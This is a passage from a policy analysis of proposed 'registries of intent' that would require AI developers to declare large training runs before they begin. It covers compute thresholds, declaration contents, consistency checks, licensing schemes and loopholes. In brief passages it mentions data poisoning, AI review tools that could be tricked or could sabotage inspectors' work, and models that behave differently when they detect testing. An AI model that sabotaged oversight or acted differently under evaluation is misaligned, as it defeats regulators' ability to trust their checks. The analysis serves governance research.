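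Those assessments come earlier than a release-time registry would, but still after a model exists. The summary mentions no duty to notify the state before a run begins. Instead, the bill would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers, defined as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. These evaluators would probably hear about a planned run and could learn far more about it than a form would show. This might make a declaration unnecessary for companies that have evaluators, but it would not reveal a run by a company that the state had not identified as a large developer.

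The question matters more because of another part of AB 1. The bill would let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). An agency can suspend only the training it knows about. If a dangerous flaw turned up in a method that several companies were using, a current list of large runs would help the agency quickly find out which ones were affected.

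SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, aims to control the pace of development. It would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing resources between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Unlike a registry of intent, the reports would record past use rather than plans. A sudden rise in the research share could suggest that a large training run had started, but only after the fact, and the report would not have to identify the model.

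*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's two main controls, which would start on 1 April 2027. A very large frontier developer could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier research and development. It would also have to wait a set period after last changing a model's weights before using that model to automate such research. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the waiting period. Lifland and colleagues support the bill because they think it could slow AI development, and they have advised one of its co-sponsors, so their criticisms of it carry some weight.

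Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called the delay a "waiting period", but it differs from the waiting period in merger law, which holds up the deal itself. Under SB 27, a developer could begin training at any time and could sell the finished model during the delay. It would have to wait only before using that model to speed up further AI research.

Several weaknesses that Lifland and colleagues find would also weaken a registry. Models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP fall outside both controls, so a company could do its research with smaller models that better algorithms had made just as useful. Each developer could choose how to count operations, and would have a reason to choose the method that gave the lowest research share. Independent verification of the published figures would not be compulsory until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the compute cap began, and the regulator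 could not audit them before then.

The definition of a very large frontier developer leaves another gap. It covers a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and has already trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP, so a well-funded newcomer preparing its first large run would be exempt. This may not matter much for a law about the pace of the leading companies, but a registry of intent with the same definition would miss the project officials were least likely to know about.

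| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main trigger | What the authority receives before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | More than 10^25 FLOP, for models intended for the EU market | Estimated compute and method, within two weeks of knowing; may arrive just after the start |
| US Commerce Department rule | Proposed in 2024, never final | Run of more than 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster | Quarterly notice of runs planned within six months, then answers to questions |
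| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | About 10^26 operations, with a cost test | Safety and security protocol |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 operations; some duties depend on revenue | No notice of a particular run |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Statement identifying the company and its owners |
| California AB 1 | Introduced 7 December 2026 | More than 10^25 FLOP; some duties depend on spending | No separate notice in the sponsor's summary; evaluators inside large developers |
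| California SB 27 | Introduced 7 December 2026 | More than $1 billion in yearly spending and a past model above 10^25 FLOP | Regular reports on compute use, not tied to a planned run |

China also requires AI companies to file with the government, but its filing rules apply to services. Under the rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in 2022, a company whose service can shape public opinion must file details of its algorithm within ten working days of launching it. The 2023 measures on generative AI extend this duty to chatbots and similar products, and also require a security assessment. They exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a very large model without filing anything under these rules, so long as the public can't use it.

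### Federal review and the threat to state laws

The voluntary federal review of new models covers those that are nearly ready for release. It has no equivalent of the quarterly notice in the 2024 draft, so a company can still plan a training run without disclosing it.

Newsweek reports that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would for three years after enactment override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The draft had not been formally introduced by early December, and the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027. If it passed as written, it could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and controlling development. A state registry of intent would be especially vulnerable to being overridden, because a duty to report a training run before it starts regulates little besides model development.

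## What would a declaration contain, and what would the regulator do with it?

Belfield drew up the fullest list of what a declaration could contain. Its eight items were meant to give practical meaning to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise that sixteen AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies agreed to assess the risks of their models "before and during training", where appropriate, and to share with governments the details they could not safely publish. A law could require developers to complete a form based on Belfield's list.

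Officials could check some of the eight items against records or with arithmetic. Others are promises that become useful only later, and the model's expected ability is a forecast that may be badly wrong.

### The eight items

The expected start and end dates matter most to testers. Governments in ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, so several of these bodies may want to test the same model in the same few weeks. The expected compute, in FLOP, would show which legal thresholds the run will cross. It would also allow a rough estimate of the run's electricity use and emissions, which Belfield counts as a reason to publish it.

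For each computing cluster, the company would give the location, the owner, the main source of energy and the total computing power. The owner's name matters most when a developer rents its chips, because the regulator can then also question the owner, which has its own records of the job. The total computing power sets an upper limit on what the run can use. Belfield hopes these details will reassure governments that no large run is going on without their knowledge, but that would also require someone to look for undeclared clusters.

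The description of the pre-training data would cover, for example, how much biological sequence data it includes and what the company has done to prevent data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a dataset to corrupt the model. Knowing about these precautions would help a regulator judge whether criminals might have tampered with the model. A full data plan would need much more detail. Even if a company reports that it has removed dangerous biology from the data, someone may later train the model on that material. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the pre-training data of protein models with downloadable weights was effective and selective, but would not necessarily withstand such fine-tuning.

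Many developers already have a scale they could use to declare a model's expected abilities, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels or Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025, and every policy in its original 2024 study used thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or automating AI research. A forecast on such a scale could help a testing body choose which models to test. In its first year AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best then available, and a declaration would let it make that choice months earlier. However, the companies' scales differ, so an official could not directly compare two companies' forecasts to see which model is more dangerous.

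The company would also explain how it will monitor the model during training. The Seoul signatories promised to develop a model further only if the remaining risks stay below their thresholds. A regulator could ask how often staff will test the model, which result would stop the run, and who has the authority to stop it. Belfield includes this item because training runs produce surprises even after careful forecasting. That makes it one of the more useful entries, since a stopping rule can still work when the forecast is wrong.

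The security section would cover buildings, staff and computers. RAND rates security on a five-level scale, and a regulator could compare the declared level with the abilities the company expects the model to have. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, at which a developer could probably thwart cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders. If a company forecast a model that hostile states would want to steal and declared security at the second level, officials could offer help or press for improvements before the weights existed. The public might learn only whether the company considers its security sufficient.

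The last item is the testing plan, which a regulator could question if it includes no outside testers or gives them too little time. Timing matters especially for uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Belfield compares them to randomised controlled trials, and says they produce better evidence than automated tests but can cost more and take longer. A company that doesn't plan one until training ends may not want to delay its release for the results.

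### A declaration that fails the consistency check

Belfield's consistency check compares the duration of the run, the compute, the size of the dataset and the expected ability. Simple multiplication links the duration to the compute. Linking the compute to the dataset, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words), requires two approximations. The standard approximation for training is six operations per parameter per token, so compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens. A common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Together, these give compute ≈ 0.3 × tokens², so an official can estimate the size of the dataset from the compute even if the company has not declared the number of parameters.

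Suppose a company files this declaration:

| Item | Declared | What the other entries suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 March to 9 June 2027, or 100 days | Consistent with the compute |
| Cluster | 50,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of it | Consistent with the compute |
| Training compute | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Dataset | 3 trillion tokens | About 24 trillion tokens |
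| Expected ability | Same as the company's current model, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP | A clear improvement |

The first three entries are consistent, but the dataset is only an eighth of the expected size, and the company plans to use more than eight times as much compute as last time for no gain in ability.

Both oddities could have innocent explanations. The model might train on the same text several times, or much of the compute might be for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. The company might be unusually cautious in its forecasts. But it might also have left out a dataset it would rather not describe, or predicted a weak model to avoid stronger safeguards.

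The regulator would therefore ask how many times the company will train the model on each document, how it will divide compute between pre-training and post-training, and how staff arrived at the forecast. The company might reply that the 3 trillion tokens are only the human-written text, and that another AI model will write 20 trillion more. This would resolve the mismatch in the data and give the regulator important information that was missing from the form. The company would still need to explain its forecast of the model's abilities.

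The rules behind the check are approximate. Many developers use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. A regulator should therefore look for severalfold differences, not differences of 20 or 30%. The check is much better at catching careless errors than fraud. A company that reduced all its figures in proportion would pass, unless the regulator had outside evidence about its chips or power supply.

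Honest companies can also fail the check, which is a more awkward problem. If researchers find a much better way to train models, their models will be more capable than the regulator would expect from the compute used. Some of the most important projects will then fail the check, and their developers will have the strongest commercial reasons not to explain why.

### From notice to approval

The middle stage of Belfield's path from notice to permission is a required risk assessment. The developer would submit evidence of the abilities and risks it expects, details of its information security and its plans for testing. It might have to present these as a safety case, as operators of nuclear power plants already do. Outside experts could comment on the submission, or independent auditors could carry out a mandatory assessment.

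The paperwork would resemble the eight items, but the regulator's job would be much harder, because an official has to judge whether a safety case is convincing, not just whether a notice is complete and makes sense. If the plan later reached the approval stage, a mistake could allow a dangerous run or block a safe one.

Belfield says the requirements should grow as AI systems become more capable and the risks rise, but does not specify the levels of capability at which they should change from notice to assessment and from assessment to approval. Legislators would have to set those levels or let the regulator set them.

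Alongside this duty, reports on security could become binding standards, and reports on large data centres could lead to audits and inspections. A government could also limit access to advanced chips to companies that take part, which would give them a reason to file before anyone caught them training in secret. Belfield expected the workload to stay small, since only a few companies could afford such training runs and each would do one or two a year.

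### The application in *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* starts with an approval process, which is where Belfield's plan might end. It adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for approving new types of aircraft, and describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration that would run it.

The developer first consults the agency informally while still developing the design, then reports how much compute it plans to use. Projects above 10^26 FLOP enter the process. The agency has some discretion, so it could also consider a model slightly below that threshold or one with an unusual design. For most of these projects, the agency then appoints a board of independent machine learning experts, its own senior officials and any consultants the board requests.

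Next the developer submits a Training Authorization Application, which has five parts. In the first, the developer specifies the model's architecture, its training data and where it will offer the finished product, marking whatever it considers a trade secret. The second is a timeline that divides the planned compute between pre-training and later stages.

The third part is the most demanding. The developer has to predict how the model will score on particular tests at various checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that engineers save regularly during training. The developer must also give a range for each prediction and supply the data and arguments behind it. The agency is unlikely to accept the application if it cannot verify that the reasoning is sound.

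Much of the rest of the declaration depends on these predictions. The fourth part sets out the developer's safety measures, including frequent tests during training. These measures must protect against abilities somewhat beyond those the developer expects. The fifth part covers security at the data centres and every other place that will hold the model, its supporting code or the credentials for accessing it. Officials could certify a data centre in advance for models up to a certain level, which would save time on later applications.

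The board then checks the application and can demand any relevant information. Once it has verified the estimates and the protections, the agency issues a Training Authorization that sets the timeline, the compute and the permitted data centres. The developer notifies the agency and starts training.

Inspectors would visit during the run, and the developer would test each checkpoint. If the developer had predicted a score of 40 to 50% on a hacking test halfway through and the model scored 65%, it would have to revise its later predictions. If these were now much higher, it would also have to strengthen its safety and security. The board could pause training in an extreme case, such as when the model matched the best in the world a third of the way through and was still improving fast. It could also pause training if it would probably not have authorized the run given the new predictions.

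*Certified Safe* argues that this would encourage honest forecasts, because a developer that forecasts too high pays for safeguards it does not need, and one that forecasts too low risks a pause. But a developer could also protect itself by giving very wide ranges, which weakens this incentive. The scheme allows wide ranges for particularly novel models, for which a narrow forecast would be most useful.

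*Certified Safe* also allows that a first version of the regime might require approval only before release, and add approval before training when models become more attractive to thieves. The checkpoint predictions could be useful even in a registry that required only notice and issued no licences. It could ask developers to name a few test results that would make them update their declaration, and leave them free to continue training.

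### Registering research plans

A newer proposal applies the same idea to research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to enforce an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. One would require organisations and researchers whose permitted work is close to banned research to register their plans with an inspection body before they begin.

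Scher suggests the body could automate the screening to avoid delays. American ethics boards for research on human subjects and the Food and Drug Administration already review studies in advance, but much more slowly than a program could. The main benefit would be preventing people from doing banned research by accident. Registration would also make violations harder to excuse, because banned work could go ahead only if the reviewers had misclassified a plan or someone had evaded registration, which would itself be a flagrant violation.

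A registry of intent without a ban would also have that second benefit. A company that trained a large model without filing could not excuse itself by saying it had misjudged how officials would view the project, because it had to file whatever it expected them to think. The regulator could also automate at least the arithmetic in Belfield's consistency check. Automating judgements about danger is riskier. Scher warns that inspectors using AI tools to review a company's code would need to know that nobody could trick the tools and that the tools were not sabotaging the work. A program that screened research plans would raise the same worries.

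Registering research would capture experiments that use too little compute to meet a registration threshold. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed no more than about eight high-end chips to work out around half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. But registering such experiments would mean collecting plans from thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, and Scher proposes it only for a world that has already agreed to a halt.

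### How well can anyone forecast abilities before training?

All three designs require someone to predict the outcome of a plan. Scher calls the effects of research inherently difficult to predict. *Certified Safe* relies most heavily on prediction, and its notes show how much is uncertain.

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, a measure of its average error on text. A developer then has to estimate how well a model with that loss will perform particular skills, such as writing software that breaks into a bank. *Certified Safe* points to a method for making this estimate but says it may not detect abilities that have yet to emerge. Forecasts can also go out of date without any change to the model. When researchers found that asking models to reason step by step improved their answers, the expected performance of every sufficiently capable model rose.

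Scher saw little improvement by June 2026, writing that the field "presently lacks a strong basis for predicting" how the inputs to development affect a model's abilities. Scher cites work from 2022 for this, so the statement is better evidence of what a specialist believes now than of any new measurement. Scher adds that the field lacks tests that remain reliable when models can tell they are being tested. If so, a regulator may struggle to check afterwards whether a forecast was right.

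*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) reports that METR found in November 2026 that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at around twice their historical rate since October 2025. Anyone extending the old trend would have expected an improvement that took about six months to take a year. This is a serious reason to doubt forecasts based on past trends, but it does not show that a developer would have misjudged a particular model from its compute and data. Anthropic also knew more about its own methods than an outsider looking at old scores.

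A registry could build up a record of companies' forecasts and later results, which would be a better test of how reliable the forecasts are. Until it has one, regulators have little reason to trust a forecast that a planned model will be safe. A forecast of danger deserves more attention, because the developer has little to gain by exaggerating the danger and the regulator can respond by scheduling tests.

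How much harm a wrong forecast does also depends on what the regulator does with it. Under a duty to notify, the regulator may have the wrong experts ready when the model is finished. Under *Certified Safe*, training may begin with weak protections and continue until a checkpoint test reveals the problem. Those tests are the best part of the scheme, because they replace the forecast with a measurement while there is still time to act. Under Scher's system, reviewers might clear a project that should never have started, and the resulting method could spread before anyone noticed. This makes the case for requiring approval before training weaker than the case for requiring notice, unless approval depends mainly on security, testing and stopping rules, which officials can inspect.

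### Disclosing how AI helps to build AI

METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research and development. AI now leads 26% of that work at the company, according to Ginns and colleagues, and OpenAI has reported an elevenfold rise over five months in the work AI agents do per researcher. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, warns that such speed-ups could outpace the ability to measure what models can do and assess the risks, though it also gives reasons progress could slow. A declaration that omitted automation would leave out one of the main reasons its forecast might be wrong.

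*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their research. The requirement would cover companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. If something important changed between reports, they would have to file again within four business days of discovering it. ARI borrowed this schedule from American securities law, under which listed companies publish quarterly accounts and report major events as they occur.

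The reports would rely mainly on figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of compute that goes to AI systems working autonomously. Companies could supplement these figures with their own estimates of how many hours of human work the AI had replaced. They would also report how much of the AI's output a person had examined, and whether supervisors had enough time and information to review it properly. Otherwise, a company could truthfully report that people review all its AI-written code even if they had only seconds to approve each change.

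*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published in October, describes an ARI framework that would give the federal government more information about AI's role in developing new models. Companies would report on their research as a whole, and mostly on work already done. This differs from a registry of intent, because an official could read several reports without learning when the next large run will start. The reports would still help an official judge a declaration. For example, if the autonomous share of a company's research compute had risen from 10% to 40% in half a year, the official should have much less confidence in a forecast based on the company's previous model.

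A registry could get some of the same benefit by adding one question to the declaration: how much of the design and testing did AI systems do without a person directing each step? The answer could change during a months-long run, so the developer would have to update it. ARI would penalise knowingly false statements and missing records, but it would protect companies that correct their own errors in good faith and never punish a company just for making a truthful disclosure. A registry would need the same protection for forecasts. Otherwise, a developer would have a reason to keep quiet if it realised halfway through training that its model would be much stronger than declared.

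## Which projects would have to be declared, and how early?

A developer subject to a registry would first have to work out whether its next project must be declared. Under most of the laws and drafts so far, that means estimating the project's training compute and comparing it with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The calculation is quick. Developers and regulators are more likely to disagree about what to include in the estimate and when the duty to file begins.

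### Estimating compute from a plan

The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where N counts only the parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

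N has to be the number of active parameters because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Someone who used the total number of parameters would get 6 × 10^25 and conclude that the model was far above the threshold.

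Now suppose a developer plans a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The decision is easy if the developer plans a European release, because the estimate is almost ten times the threshold there. California's SB 53 and the 2024 federal proposal set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and pre-training alone falls 4% short of that. But if post-training adds 20%, the total rises to about 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold.

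A few years ago the same plan would probably have stayed below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that pre-training once took roughly 99% of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20% of the total and expected the share to grow. So a developer can't decide whether to file from the pre-training plan alone. It also has to estimate how much reinforcement learning it will do months later, which may depend on how well that training works.

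The answer also depends on whether pre-training and post-training count as one run. SB 53 counts the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with that of the original run, so this developer would be over the threshold. The U.S. Department of Commerce's draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), applied its threshold to "any AI model training run", which it defined as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning. Under that definition, a developer could have argued that it was planning two runs, of 9.6 × 10^25 and 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and had to report neither.

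Estimates of training compute made before training are inexact, and the European Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. A model estimated at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore use between about 6.7 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26. A registry with a 10^26 threshold could require a declaration whenever the top of the error range exceeds 10^26, which would cover any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^25.

A developer can also avoid filing by planning to train on less data. Cutting the example from 40 trillion tokens to 34 trillion brings its total, including post-training, to 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and would probably make the model only slightly weaker. Heim and Koessler are right that reducing compute makes a model less capable, but near the threshold the loss is too small to deter anyone.

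### What goes into the total

Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that lawmakers must answer when they set a compute threshold. Should the total include the compute another AI model used to write some of the training text? If a run crashes and engineers restart it from a saved checkpoint, does the repeated compute count twice? Eleven days after they published the list, the European Commission issued its guidelines, which settle some of these questions for Europe.

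Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all the compute that contributes to the model's abilities. If a developer trains on synthetic data that it keeps private, it has to count the compute used to generate that data, including discarded samples. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, so if an earlier model of the same size generated half of the 40 trillion tokens in the example, that would add 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and take the project past 10^26 before any post-training. If the developer kept only one generated sample in ten, generating the text would take 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than training on it.

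Developers can exclude safety tests, failed experiments, and the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning from their total. They can also exclude the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, so a developer close to the threshold could lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, though this would also give the data to its rivals.

Outsiders struggle to check this. By mid-2025 the research organisation Epoch AI had identified 33 published models that it believed had passed 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not rule out. Its estimates of compute from models' test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is a good reason to ask developers for the figure directly and to make them keep their calculations.

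### Testing the filing dates

When the Commerce Department announced in January 2024 that it would require reports, *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024) presented the plan as advance warning of future breakthroughs. The draft rule that followed in September would have given such warning only for runs that companies planned well ahead. Notices would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and each would have had to cover the next six months.

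The table compares those dates with the European limit of two weeks. It assumes that the developer estimates its compute on the day it decides to go ahead, that the run exceeds both thresholds, and that the developer intends to release the model in Europe.

| Decision and start | First notice under the US proposal | Latest notice under the EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decided 15 April, begins 1 September | 15 April, 139 days before the start | 29 April, 125 days before |
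| Decided 15 April, begins 1 November | 15 July, 109 days before | 29 April, 186 days before |
| Decided 20 July, begins 20 August | 15 October, 56 days after the start | 3 August, 17 days before |
| Decided 19 August, begins 20 August | 15 October, 56 days after | 2 September, 13 days after |

The US proposal works well for the September run but less well for the run that begins on 20 August. If the bureau had sent its questions on 15 October, the company would have had until 14 November to answer, four days before a 90-day run would have finished. A company that decided on 16 July and started the same day could have finished a 90-day run before its first notice was due.

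Few companies would start a large pre-training run a month after deciding on it, given the planning and internal checks that Belfield describes. Reinforcement learning on an existing model could expand faster because the company already has the model and perhaps the chips. Staff could decide in July to do much more of it in August.

The European rule handles late decisions better because its deadline depends on when the developer knows, rather than on a fixed date. However, the developer largely controls when it "knows". A registry could mostly fix this by requiring developers to file a declaration within two weeks of deciding to reserve chips for the run, and always before the run begins. This wouldn't create a waiting period, because a company could file and start the run on the same day. Quarterly notices would still be a useful supplement, since they would show officials which plans companies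 had postponed or dropped.

### Does training still have a first day?

For a model built from scratch, "before training" is clear enough, because engineers start a large training job on a known date. Much of the work that now makes models more capable has no such start date.

DeepSeek made R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, by further training DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the two as one model, and so would the European Commission's rule that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run. A registry that followed that rule, with a threshold low enough to cover V3, would have received a declaration for V3 and no new one for R1. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that nearly every major regulation then in force or in draft relied on the assumption that bigger pre-training runs were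 the main source of progress.

A registry could instead require a new declaration for a large block of post-training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that American rules count fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The figure is based on a finding that fine-tuning raised performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reached 14.4% of that compute. The paper cautions that the experiments behind its estimates were not designed to measure savings in compute. Newer reinforcement learning methods can produce larger gains with less compute, so 15% is probably too high for a registry meant to cover them.

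Distillation causes a different problem, because a small "student" model trained to imitate a larger "teacher" acquires much of the teacher's ability with relatively little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models like this can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, and they want regulators to adjust for it. With a tenfold adjustment, a student trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 8 × 10^25 and pass the European threshold. The Commission's guidelines do not require developers to count the teacher's training. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the amendments of March 2026 removed them, according to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

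For a registry of intent, the omission does little harm when a company distils its own model, because it would already have declared the original. It matters more when a developer distils another company's model by collecting its answers, because the developer would not have to declare the new model and the other company might not know it existed.

Developers can also expand a trained model by adding parameters and continuing to train it. The Commission counts the compute that went into the original weights. But Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expansion saves 20 to 76% of the compute needed to train from scratch, so an expanded model with a total of 6 × 10^25 FLOP might match one trained from scratch with between 7.5 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

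Continuous learning would be hardest to fit into a registry. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if models kept learning from their users after release, lawmakers would have to decide whether all the compute used to run them counts as training compute. If it does, any popular model, however weak, would eventually pass the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether a small model should be covered if a larger, regulated model discovered its design. AI systems now do so much of the research at leading companies that covering such models would bring in almost everything those companies train.

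For this kind of work, regular updates would be more useful to a registry than trying to identify a starting date. A company could report every quarter how much further training it planned for each of its main models, and file again if it decided to do much more.

### Too many declarations and too few

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as chips improve and spending rises. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

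The higher threshold has the same problem a few years later. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. That would mean roughly one new model a week, whereas Belfield expected a few companies to each do one or two runs a year. The projection is uncertain, and Epoch AI's three scenarios range from 61 to 528 models for 2030. It also excludes models that developers never announce, which a registry of intent would include.

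Regulators could raise the threshold as the field advances. If they set it at a tenth of the size of the largest training run, Epoch AI's middle scenario suggests that about 11 models a year would have to be declared near 2030, which a small office could manage. Developers wouldn't know how large their rivals' runs were, so the authority would have to publish the figure and give enough notice that nobody's plans suddenly became reportable. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a suitable division of labour, in which legislators write the basic definition and an agency issues a more technical one that it can update.

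Raising the training compute threshold reduces paperwork, but it also lets developers train more capable models without declaring them. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a threshold is useful only if models below it remain non-dangerous. That condition gets harder to meet each year as algorithms improve and developers reuse existing models. *Beyond Training* adds that a model allowed to think longer, or to try a problem many times, may need only 10^24 FLOP of training to do what would otherwise take 10^26. Such a model would fall below even the European threshold.

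### Compute, ability, cost or company?

Lawmakers could use a different trigger, or combine several. Each would make its own mistakes.

| Trigger | Whom it would miss | Whom it would catch needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative training compute | Makers of small reasoning models, distilled models and specialised biology models | Developers well behind the leaders, as compute gets cheaper |
| Ability | Developers that forecast too low or avoid looking | Developers whose models turn out weaker than forecast |
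| Cost of the run | Efficient developers, and those with free or cheap computing time | Developers that pay high prices for chips |
| Company spending | Universities, small open-weight developers and some newcomers | Large companies, for their harmless projects |

Epoch AI's list shows that a compute threshold can include models of little concern and miss more capable ones. The list includes Metabrain, a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Few people worried about catastrophic risk would have given it priority over OpenAI's o3-mini, which was probably below the threshold because of its small size. Yet Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding.

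Biology is another gap. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, used 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still classify it by decision, but the Commission would first need to know about the model. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. That would have covered a model like ESM3, but the Commerce Department's draft rule did not include the lower threshold.

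A lower threshold for biology would bring universities into the registry. The draft American rule included academic institutions and individuals, but its threshold of 10^26 FLOP was too high for this to matter much. To reach it, a university would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days, assuming each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed. At 10^23 FLOP, a laboratory could reach the threshold with 100 of these chips in a month, and most of the projects it declared would be ordinary medical or biological research. A registry could limit the burden by asking such laboratories to fill in a much shorter form, mainly about the kinds of sequences in the data.

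Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, face the same compute test as everyone else when they train from scratch. In Europe, the limit for people who modify these models is normally a third of the original training compute. If the model is in the systemic-risk class and the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit drops to a third of 10^25 FLOP. For a model like the 9.6 × 10^25 example, a modifier could use about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP if the developer had published its figures, but only 3.3 × 10^24 if it had not. A much smaller company could therefore have to file because the original developer kept its figures secret.

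Many critics of compute thresholds prefer to define the frontier by what models can do. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants a federal agency to draw up such a definition with the industry and keep it current. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) accepts compute as a workable proxy but also wants definitions to focus more on ability. These are sensible proposals for rules that apply to finished models, but a registry of intent needs a filing rule that regulators can apply before anyone can test the model.

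Ball and Ramakrishnan add that an ability trigger would reward developers for not investigating or disclosing dangerous abilities. That objection is especially strong for a registry, where a developer could avoid filing by forecasting modest abilities. Ability works better as a backstop that would require a developer to file if tests during training showed that an undeclared model had reached a specified level.

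A threshold based on the cost of the run is easier for legislators to understand, and it exempts small companies. But the same training run gets cheaper over time. At $2 an hour for each of the chips described above, the 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP example would cost about $160 million. With chips twice as fast at the same hourly price, it would cost $80 million and fall below a $100 million threshold like the one New York dropped in March 2026. Legislators would also have to decide what price to use for a company that owns its chips, or a university that gets free time on a public supercomputer.

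Ball and Ramakrishnan would look at the company instead. Their sample clause covers any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Counting planned spending would bring in a well-funded newcomer preparing its first large run. Two California measures could leave such a company out. The controls in SB 27, the bill introduced in December, apply only to companies that have already trained a large model. SB 53, the law in force, applies its strictest rules only to developers with $500 million or more in revenue, as Maldonado notes. The number of companies near the frontier also changes more slowly than their training methods, and generalist officials can follow it more easily.

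Under this approach, a company would report at regular intervals and whenever it made a major decision likely to produce a substantial gain in ability. It would not matter whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new kind of training. This solves much of the problem with continuous learning and reinforcement learning. But the company would still judge which decisions are major, and it could call a project routine to keep it quiet. A registry could limit that discretion by requiring a declaration for any job using more than a set share of the company's research compute.

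A company could try to avoid company-based rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. They admit that company-based rules might not be enough if dangerous models from developers behind the frontier became common, and that they have no very good answer for how to regulate those developers.

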